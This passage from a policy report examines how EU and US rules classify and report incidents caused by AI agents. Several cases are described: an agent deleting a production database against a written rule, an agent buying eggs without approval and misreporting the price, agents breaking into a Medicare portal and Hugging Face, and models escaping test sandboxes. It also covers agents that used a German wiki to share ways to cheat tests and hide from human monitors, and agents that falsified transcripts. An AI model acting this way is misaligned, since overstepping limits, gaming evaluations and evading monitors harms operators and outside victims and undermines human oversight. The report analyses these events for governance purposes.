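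Categories of cause do not separate agent incidents from other incidents. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomy* (2018) is the source of the cause categories that ENISA uses. It lists five: system failures, natural phenomena, human errors, malicious actions and third-party failures. The PocketOS deletion could reasonably go into three of them. It was a system failure if the agent is software that malfunctioned, a human error if the cause was a token with excessive permissions left in a file, and a third-party failure from the rental businesses' point of view. An agency in the position of Services Australia might record the intrusion as a malicious action. A reader who searched any one category would find only some of the agent incidents, mixed with a much larger number of ordinary faults.

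DORA's reporting template (published on EUR-Lex) has much the same difficulty. Its broad root-cause categories are malicious actions, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error and external events. If an agent deletes the wrong target, the bank could classify the incident as a process failure, a system failure or a human error, depending on whether it blames its controls, the software or the person who set up the agent.

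Published statistics contain even less detail. *Informe brechas junio 2026* (2026) reports that the AEPD received 518 breach notifications in June 2026, 81 of them with cross-border implications. The agency's *Informe brechas febrero 2026* (2026) breaks notifications down by region and gives the approximate number of people informed. Figures like these cannot show how many breaches agents caused.

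NIS2 offers an opportunity to add the missing field, a single question about whether an AI agent took part. This would make these incidents searchable without changing who has to report. In May 2026, member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed common reporting templates, which the Commission plans to make mandatory through an implementing act, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* (2026) explains that the EDPB's form, by contrast, will be voluntary for national authorities, and that the level of detail in the NIS2 templates is not yet known.

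### The planned single entry point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. ENISA would run the portal. An organisation would submit a report once, and the portal would pass it to the right authorities. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists all four laws among those the portal would cover.

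According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the portal would change how NIS2 reports are submitted, but not which events must be reported or what the reports contain. A small firm outside NIS2 would remain outside it. Combining the reports could still help a little, because an analyst could more easily see that a supplier's NIS2 report and its customers' GDPR notifications concerned the same deletion. But somebody would still need to have recorded that an agent was involved.

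A single EU portal now looks less likely. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected in March 2026 that it would add complexity (Council of the EU, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, 2026). The Council, which represents national governments, agreed in October to replace it with an entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

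The Commission's plan did not include reports under the EU AI Act, which has its own category of serious incident. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a paper from the technology industry's European association, asks the Commission to include them and to adopt one common template. The security report and the AI safety report about an agent would then go into the same system, if both laws covered the event.

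Another part of the Commission's proposal could reduce the number of agent mistakes reported to regulators. Controllers would have to report a personal data breach only if it was likely to create a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. Losing car-rental bookings for a weekend would probably not meet that threshold. Of the four laws, only the GDPR is likely to bring a deletion at a firm as small as PocketOS to a regulator, and after this change it probably would not.

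## The US government's separate category for AI control incidents

European incident forms record what happened to data or a service, and none has a dedicated place to record that an AI agent was involved. In October 2026, three US agencies instead defined a category by what the agent did. They call it an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. An event belongs in this category if an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaches limits set by its operator, even if no data is harmed. The category excludes events in which the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

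The deletion at PocketOS and the intrusion into the Medicare portal both fit this definition, and the egg purchase would fit if it had been larger. The category therefore includes the kind of event that security definitions cover least well. But reporting is voluntary, and the agencies wrote their guidance mainly for companies that train and test advanced agents.

### The two categories proposed in May

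In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government asked NIST, the standards agency, to help make AI part of ordinary incident response. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on this. In the invitation, NIST described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk".

At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories of incident. "AI Under Attack" covers attacks on an AI system, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. An "AI-induced incident" is one in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm. NIST planned to update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI and, in a separate workstream, to produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

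The working definition of an AI-induced incident would cover the PocketOS deletion, because a malfunctioning AI system caused harm. But the category also includes deliberate misuse, so a count of AI-induced incidents would not show how many were accidents. Raunak and Cihon's examples range from a state using AI accounts to run cyber operations to a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. The planned recommendations would focus on harm to national security and public safety, which would leave out the PocketOS deletion and the egg purchase.

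In another talk that day, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) considered whether to update NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61. Nelson listed three roles that AI can play in an incident. It can be the victim or target, it can deceive people, or it can be a "force-multiplier" that makes one side more effective. An attacker might use AI to write better phishing emails or run a whole campaign, while a defender might use it to detect intruders. AI serves an attacker or a defender in the last two roles, and none of the three describes an agent that damages its own operator's systems while trying to do its job.

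Johansen also divides AI incidents into three groups in *Preparing IR for AI Incidents with Gerard Johansen*, a webcast for security staff. The first two cover attackers who use AI and attackers who target it. The third, the "internally generated AI incident", has no counterpart in Nelson's list.

NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, more than 400 people took part. The bulletin mentions harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", and "unintended actions" describes the PocketOS agent's behaviour better than anything in Nelson's list. NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It also plans to clarify who is responsible for what among developers, deployers (the organisations that put a system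 to use) and users, which the workshop evidently had not settled.

### What counts as a control incident

By the time the report came out, NIST had already helped to write a narrower definition. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) released on 16 October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at such companies think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

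The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight.

The definition of an "SI agent" covers a system with at least one generative model and software that gives it tools. It sets no minimum level of capability, so it includes ordinary coding assistants, even though the name suggests an advanced system.

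#### Significant

The word "significant" applies to the agent's actions, and the agencies give no threshold for it. The actions do not have to affect anyone outside the organisation. An agent that switched off its own monitoring during a test could therefore cause a control incident without harming anybody.

The NSA's press release (2026) summarised the definition differently, referring to significant actions "with real-world impacts". Under that wording, an event confined to a test environment might not count. The joint document is more authoritative, but a company that relied on the press release could set its threshold too high.

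Either version has a much lower threshold than "loss of control", a similar-sounding term from work on catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for failures of human oversight with potentially catastrophic consequences. The PocketOS deletion can be a control incident even though it fell far short of either definition, because the agent sent one damaging request and the company got its data back.

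#### Uninstructed

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injection, because the planted text is an adversary's instruction. The agencies also exclude models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately built in. These exclusions separate attacks on agents, which security teams already study, from harm that agents cause on their own initiative.

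A footnote explains that the agencies would not treat the result of a prompt injection as the "primary cause" of a control incident. Some cases will involve both an attack and actions the agent takes unasked. Suppose planted text tells an agent to copy a file, and the agent then deletes the access logs without being asked. The attacker instructed the copying but arguably not the deletion, so the deletion could be a separate control incident.

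Misleading information is different from an adversary's instruction. If a colleague's outdated note causes an agent to delete the wrong server, nobody has directed the deletion. The same applies when agents give each other work, as they did before the intrusion at Hugging Face. An agent that passes on a task is neither the operator nor, normally, an adversary, so the actions of the agents that receive it are still uninstructed.

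The definition is less clear about users, because the agencies do not define "operator" or mention users as a source of instructions. The operator and the user are usually the same in a company's own tests, but often differ with a public product. Suppose a well-meaning customer tells a hosted agent to do something that its operator forbids. Under the definition's literal wording, the action is uninstructed, because neither the operator nor an adversary asked for it. Under the NSA's summary, it is not, because the summary refers to actions outside "the user's intent" and the customer intended this one. The literal reading seems odd, and the agencies could avoid it by adding users to the definition.

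#### Explicit or implicit policies

Under the federal cybersecurity definition, an agent's mistake may count as an incident only because it broke a security policy, so whether it counts can depend on what the organisation has written down. A control incident, however, can involve breaking an implicit policy. For example, if an operator asks an agent to research public spending and the agent breaks into government servers, that can be a control incident even if the operator had no written rule against it.

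This closes a gap but makes the result harder to check, because an operator that does not want to report an incident can say that it never had such a policy, and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise. The agencies also advise operators to give agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and any restrictions. Operators that do this will have fewer such disputes because more of their limits will be explicit.

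#### Imposed by the operator

Whether an event is a control incident depends on the limits set by the agent's operator, even when somebody else suffers the harm. In the Medicare case, the agent got past blocks that protected Services Australia's portal, but OpenAI had not imposed those blocks. The access is a control incident because it also went beyond what OpenAI had authorised.

If a reckless company told its agent to obtain some data by any means necessary, and the agent broke into a server, the company could argue that the agent had stayed within its instructions. The break-in might then not count as a control incident, but it would still be recorded as a cybersecurity incident for the victim.

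### Whether an honest mistake compromises a policy

The hardest word in the definition to apply is "compromise", which in security usually means to defeat or weaken a control. An agent that finds a way around a network block has clearly done this, but an agent that deletes a production database after mistaking it for a test copy may not have compromised anything.

If the category excludes mistakes about scope, it could miss many of the accidents that agents cause. Acting on the wrong target was the most common root cause of real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

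The wording gives some support to a narrow reading. The agencies quote the federal cybersecurity definition in a footnote, which refers to a "violation" of security policies, but they chose a stronger word for control incidents. Many of their technical recommendations also concern agents that evade restrictions. For example, they advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to restrict hidden ways for agents to communicate or persist.

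There are better arguments for a broad reading. The definition does not require the agent to know about the limit, and it includes implicit policies, which an agent can easily breach without noticing. The agencies describe their subject as incidents in which systems "do not act as intended or authorized", which includes mistakes. A knowledge requirement would also be very hard to apply. Wang and colleagues checked harmful sessions for whether the agent had named the hazard before acting, and found none in which it had, so an investigator could rarely show that an agent had knowingly breached a limit.

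Even on a broad reading, an error is a control incident only if the agent crosses a limit that defines the scope of its task or ensures human oversight. The general expectation that an agent will do its work properly does neither. Anthropic's Cowork agent, which lost documents while reorganising them, arguably just did its task badly. OpenAI's coding agent went outside the scope of its task when it chose the wrong virtual machines. An agency that wanted consistent reports could make the broad reading explicit by adding "whether or not the agent recognised the limit".

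### The agent as source and the system as target

The agencies explain in a footnote that a control incident has an AI system as its source, while a cybersecurity incident has a computer system, or the information on it, as its target. One event can therefore be both. If an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions, the company running the agent has a control incident and the server's owner has a cybersecurity incident.

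A control incident can also happen without any cybersecurity incident. The footnote gives several examples outside the cyber domain, including agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions without authorisation. The egg purchase belongs to the last type. It did not meet the security definitions because it harmed no data and broke no system, but a control incident doesn't require either kind of damage.

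The source–target distinction resembles the May workshop's distinction between subject and object, but the categories differ. An AI-induced incident requires harm and can be deliberate misuse. A control incident does not require harm, and it excludes actions that an operator or adversary directed. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a bank, the result could be an AI-induced incident but not a control incident. An agent that evades its monitor without doing damage could cause a control incident, but the lack of harm rules out an AI-induced one.

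The definition can cover an agent that deletes its operator's database, but the examples in the footnotes do not include accidental deletion. The NSA's press release also omits it, listing only unsanctioned network activity, data exfiltration and system compromise. Someone who learned the category from these examples would probably think of an escape or a break-in, although data loss was the most common harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

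### Near misses

The agencies define a near miss as an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This differs from the ordinary meaning, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

The difference would matter if Railway's 48-hour delay had applied to the PocketOS deletion. The company would have recovered its database, so most people would call the event a near miss. But the agent would still have issued a destructive command that its operator's rules prohibited, and since a control incident does not require harm, the event would arguably have been a full control incident. It would more clearly have been a near miss if the agent had tried to delete the database with the token and a limit on its access had blocked it.

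Recording such events is useful because they reveal weak controls before anybody suffers a loss. They can also be easier to investigate, since at least one safeguard has worked. But the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is broad. The agencies tell companies to expect agents to exploit misconfigurations frequently, so almost any misconfiguration an agent encounters creates a foreseeable risk. If one company took the definition literally and recorded many trivial near misses, while another recorded only attempts that a control had blocked, their totals would not be comparable.

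### The three events under the new definition

| Event | Was the action uninstructed? | The operator's limit | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Yes | A written project rule against destructive commands | Yes |
| Egg purchase | Yes | OpenAI's requirement that the agent ask before ordering | Only if a $31.43 purchase is "significant" |
| Medicare access | Yes, as far as the public record shows | An implicit limit on what a research task allowed | Yes |

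PocketOS is a fairly easy case because the agent broke an explicit rule. Classifying it as an AI control incident also avoids the question of whether an agent with a valid token acts "without lawful authority", which makes the federal cybersecurity definition uncertain. The question doesn't arise here because having a valid token doesn't mean the agent was instructed to take the action.

The egg purchase meets every condition except perhaps significance. OpenAI required approval so that a person could oversee the purchase. If the agent had spent $31,430, the same reasoning would make it a control incident. By contrast, most of the main US security definitions would exclude the purchase at any price.

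The guidance seems designed for events like the Medicare access. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, reports that it is aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards. The new definition also treats an agent's entry into someone else's server as an incident at the developer, which has the evidence. Under the US cybersecurity rules, the developer may have no incident of its own to report.

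### What the agencies ask companies to report

The ten practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. The last three, on reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). An event like the Medicare access could therefore lead to three reports. The victim would learn that an agent had entered its systems, officials could look for a pattern across companies, and other developers could learn which control had failed.

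These practices are voluntary. A developer that kept a control incident to itself would be ignoring the agencies' advice but would not be breaking any rule. The guidance may also apply to deployers, but its intended audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The definition covers the PocketOS deletion because it includes incidents during an agent's "use". But PocketOS was an ordinary customer using a coding tool, and a small software company has little reason to read a document about training superintelligence.

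A company that wanted to notify the government could use CISA's incident form, which accepts voluntary reports. However, CISA describes the form as a way to report computer security incidents and quotes the federal cybersecurity definition of an incident. The Medicare access would easily fit that definition, while an unauthorised purchase would fit only if it broke a relevant policy. Adding a question about whether an agent acted without instructions would make the form much more useful for control incidents.

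#### Severity

The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses. They list a common approach to severity as future work. Until then, two developers could rate the same event differently and respond to it differently, because some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents.

CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* offer a partial model for rating control incidents. They classify a cybersecurity incident by its effect on an organisation's functions, its effect on information and how difficult recovery will be. The PocketOS deletion would score on all three. Even a very large unauthorised payment might score on none of them. The same is true of an agent that deceives its monitor but causes no damage, although that may worry a developer more. A scale for control incidents would need to measure which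 limit the agent crossed as well as what it damaged.

#### Noticing the incident

Companies can report only the incidents they notice. OpenAI found the Medicare access weeks after it happened, in a review of past agent runs. The agencies recommend monitoring for unexpected activity but caution against relying only on other AI systems to do it.

That would change current practice. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in test environments. Painter attributed this to the volume of data. The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Critics already complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small organisations, including METR, and ask why the companies do not use established incident response firms. More auditors would help outsiders trust a company's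 count of control incidents, since otherwise the company alone decides what was significant and what it had implicitly prohibited.

### Whether agent incidents need their own category

One argument for a separate category is that investigating an agent's actions requires different evidence from investigating an intrusion. A security team investigating an intrusion looks at network traffic, malware and stolen credentials, but to find out why an agent deleted a database, it needs the prompts, the tool calls and whatever the agent had read. Ezell and colleagues argued in 2025 that agent incidents require reporting processes beyond those of existing AI incident initiatives, partly because the developer holds the useful information.

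Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, similarly argues that security frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address cases where nobody can observe an AI system's reasons for a decision or control its abnormal behaviour. An organisation that cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down far more than necessary. Japan AISI therefore proposes judging systems by how well people can observe and contain them.

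The remedies differ too. After an attack, a team removes the intruder, replaces stolen credentials and repairs the flaw. If no one attacked the agent, there is no intruder to remove, and the agent may repeat its mistake. The agencies' seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. This suits an agent that has crossed a limit by itself, because the limit may not hold next time.

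A separate category would also produce better statistics. A deletion by an AI agent can currently appear in official figures as a system failure or a human error, which makes it impossible to count such events.

The main argument against a separate category is that responders often do not know at first which kind of incident they have. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advised organisations at the May workshop to document where a compromise could hide behind "normal" behaviour. A malfunction can also look like an attack. The exclusion of prompt injection makes classification harder, because investigators may need weeks to establish whether it occurred. If a company recorded a control incident and found a planted instruction a month later, the event would no longer qualify.

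The same people also tend to respond in both situations. Saul advises listing every key and service account that an AI system can use, and deciding in advance what staff can isolate without breaking the live service. Both steps would have helped at PocketOS and would also help against a thief. The agencies base their practices on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and incident guide, which suggests that much of the response is the same and that the new category adds to it.

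Separate categories can also leave an event with no team handling it. Security staff may assume that a break-in by a misbehaving agent is the AI researchers' responsibility, while the researchers assume it is security's. Services Australia's staff at first treated OpenAI's email as a report of a flaw, which shows how a label can misdirect a report and delay the response. One case does not prove that a new category would cause more such delays, but it is a reason to be careful about giving each category its own form and recipient.

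These objections are strong if the two categories are exclusive, but much weaker if one event can carry both labels. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 2021 that offers a precedent for keeping everything together. It put unintentional failures, including "unauthorized decisions", and deliberate attacks under the single heading of "AI incident". The agencies' footnote on sources and targets also allows one event to carry both labels. A security team could open a single record as soon as it saw the damage, and add "control incident" once the logs supported it. Control incidents would still be counted separately, and nobody would have to choose a category on the first day.

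### Victims

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* (Parnes, 2026), a TechRadar opinion piece from 3 December, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly fair, because the agencies wrote mainly for companies whose agents might escape rather than for organisations that find somebody else's agent in their systems.

Two of the practices do address victims. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, and the section on preparation recommends channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and share information. Those channels would help a victim that had noticed strange activity, but in the Medicare case Services Australia had noticed nothing, so OpenAI had to contact it. OpenAI sent its email roughly four weeks after documenting the access, a delay that prompt coordination could have avoided.

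But both practices depend on the developer. A victim may not know whose agent it is dealing with, and even then it cannot use voluntary guidance to demand the prompts and transcripts that would explain the intrusion. It can still prepare. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks in a readiness checklist whether a company's response plan covers a vendor's internal test that breaches the company's systems. The plan should specify whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. This advice works best when the developer is already a supplier, with a contract and a contact person. Services Australia had not chosen to use OpenAI's agent, so it could not have relied on a contract to obtain the logs.

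## AI safety laws and the severity of harm they require

Reporting an AI control incident in the US is voluntary, and an event can qualify without harming anybody. AI safety laws make reporting mandatory. They do not require an attacker, so an agent's mistake can count, but most of their categories apply only after somebody has died or suffered some other serious harm. None of the three example events clearly reaches that level.

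These laws are recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California adopted SB 53 that September, and New York later adopted the RAISE Act.

### The EU AI Act's "serious incident"

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" occurs when an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving the system, causes one or more of these harms, directly or indirectly:

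- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention intent or authority, so an event can qualify even if the agent used a valid token. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes a malfunction as any function that does not perform as intended, and lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. The malfunction must cause the harm, but it can do so indirectly, as when a faulty scan analysis leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. An agent that deletes a database while fixing a login problem has clearly malfunctioned. But if a safeguard stops the deletion in time, there is no serious incident,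 because the harm has to occur.

Under Article 73, the system's provider (the company that supplies it) must report an incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", an unlawful act that harms people's shared interests in several member states. A provider can send an incomplete report first, before it knows the cause.

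The duty applies only to high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in fields such as recruitment, education, migration and biometrics, and systems built into regulated products such as lifts. A general coding assistant or shopping agent is not normally high-risk. The three example events would therefore fall outside Article 73 even if they had happened in Europe and caused far more damage.

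If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties for a high-risk system, the AI Act requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The draft guidance applies this exception to AI used in electricity, water and digital infrastructure, where NIS2 requires reports, and to some AI used by financial firms under DORA. If an agent blacked out a city by mistake, the blackout would probably be recorded in a NIS2 report. That report might not mention the agent, and the AI regulator might not receive a separate report.

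### What the postponement does to the duty

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the regulation postponed most of the obligations in Chapter III of the act. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

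Article 73 is in a different chapter, and Pustozerova and colleagues say it applies from 2 August 2026, with no postponement. Formally, then, providers of high-risk systems already have to report serious incidents. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Chapter III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new dates as applying to systems classified under that article. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, and that Article 73 therefore does not apply to any system until then.

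Article 73 will probably produce few reports before the end of 2027, even if it still applies. A regulator could argue that it does, because lawmakers did not postpone it along with the rules in Chapter III. But the reporting duty relies on those rules. They require logs and the technical documentation against which the draft guidance would judge a malfunction. They also require deployers to tell a system's provider about serious incidents, and without that requirement a provider may never learn of an incident at a customer's site.

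### Whether a wiped database is "serious harm to property"

Once the rules apply in full, a high-risk system could still delete a commercial database. For example, a recruitment agent might erase an employer's staff records while tidying up old applications. Whether its provider had to report this would probably depend on whether the loss counted as "serious harm to property".

The European Commission's draft treats property damage as serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but it is not decisive. Other factors are the property's cultural significance, the effect on people's livelihoods, whether it can be restored, and any wider consequences.

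A wiped database cannot serve its purpose, and at PocketOS the loss also disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it. But the data were recovered within two days, which counts against classifying the harm as serious. The 5% test is also hard to apply, because a company that builds its own database never paid a purchase price for it. The test seems designed for physical objects, and the draft does not specify whether data are property.

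Elsewhere, the draft does treat lost data as a grave harm. A disruption of critical infrastructure can be irreversible if it destroys essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore. It seems natural to conclude that a permanent loss of business records can be serious too, since it can ruin a company more surely than a broken machine can, although one could also infer that the Commission meant lost records to matter only in critical infrastructure. On the broader reading, an unrecoverable deletion would probably qualify, while a deletion like the one at PocketOS probably would not.

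A provider might also blame the customer, because the draft excludes unexpected user errors. It limits reportable harm to cases where people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A provider could argue that a customer who left a powerful token in a file where an agent could find it made a user error. But people do this often enough that a provider of agents should expect it.

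An incident might also be reportable under the fundamental-rights category, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. But the draft would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Its examples are mostly of discrimination, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Losing some renters' bookings for a weekend is far less serious than these examples.

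### A separate route for the largest models

The AI Act also has a reporting duty that applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, whose Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, to show that they comply.

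The code's reporting deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident. Signatories have 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, and 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. They must report the most severe incidents within 2 days. The breach category is important for agents because a break-in may not injure anyone or destroy property, so it can be hard to fit into the act's four kinds of harm.

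OpenAI, which signed the code in 2025, told the AI Office about its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required a report of the intrusion but might not require one for future incidents.

The act may not cover models that companies have not released, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Hugging Face intrusion involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. If only the pre-release model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the intrusion. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal, so the same argument might apply to it.

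#### The German wiki

A less harmful event tested the lower end of the European threshold. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they shared ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and hide their behaviour from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. The agents left about 18,000 messages.

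On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. He added that "we have seen many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He did not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met any deadline.

OpenAI may not have had to file its serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and unwanted messages on a dormant wiki are hardly serious harm to property. The breach category does not fit well either, because anyone could edit the site. Hennis suggests that the code encourages reports in such borderline cases by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI was also under public pressure by then, since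 Reuters had reported that its leaders had known about the wiki for weeks.

OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, or AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed such a standard, but agrees that the wiki event does not fit the standard's categories cleanly.

Hennis finds that the code does refer to near misses in three measures, which concern identifying risks, reassessing a company's safety framework and updating its reports on a model. A company that follows the code would therefore have reason to study something like the wiki episode even if it did not have to report it, but the record would stay mostly inside the company.

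The reports filed so far do not seem to have given the Commission everything it wanted. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If reporting were working well, the Commission would presumably already know the number of serious incidents. It may also be asking about events below the threshold, which the companies did not have to report.

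### California's SB 53, clause by clause

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four clauses that define such an incident, none of which requires an attacker.

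The model weights clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, if this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. An agent that copied its own weights to another server could meet the clause's first condition, but the event would be reportable under the clause only if somebody was hurt. None of the example events involved weights.

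The **catastrophic risk** clause covers harm that results when such a risk materialises. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law counts only certain types of risk, and only above a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the damage. The PocketOS deletion and the egg purchase are far below the threshold.

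**Loss of control.** This clause covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough, but property damage of any amount does not count. If an agent wiped the databases of a thousand companies and nobody was hurt, its developer would not have to report it under this clause. The PocketOS incident also falls outside the clause because nobody was injured, even if the agent was out of control for nine seconds.

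The last clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It does not require any harm, but the behaviour must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The PocketOS agent admitted what it had done, and nothing suggests that it deceived Anthropic. Operator misreported the price of the eggs to its user, but this did not weaken OpenAI's controls. The Medicare agent got past Services Australia's blocks, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

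None of the three events is therefore reportable. Even a reportable incident would leave a fairly thin record, which the public may never see. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last item would at least distinguish an event like the Medicare access from one at a customer.

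New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The change allows a single injury, or deception without any injury, to count in New York. It also lets a developer exclude an event like the PocketOS deletion in both states for the same reasons.

### Whether California required reports of OpenAI's incidents

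Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to Mission Local, the law did not cover the German wiki either.

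KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI did not have to report the hack. The hack did not cause the injury or catastrophic harm the law requires, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason explains why three of the four clauses did not apply. The second is weaker because the exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws.

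There is a reasonable case that the deception clause did apply. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is not obviously one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", but a false transcript also misleads anyone who uses it to monitor the agent. The wiki agents were sharing tips on how to hide from human monitors. It is harder to establish whether this behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law leaves that judgment first to the developer, which has an obvious interest in deciding that it did not. METR published its findings about the falsified transcripts more than two weeks after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about them when he spoke.

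Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had reached SB 53's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

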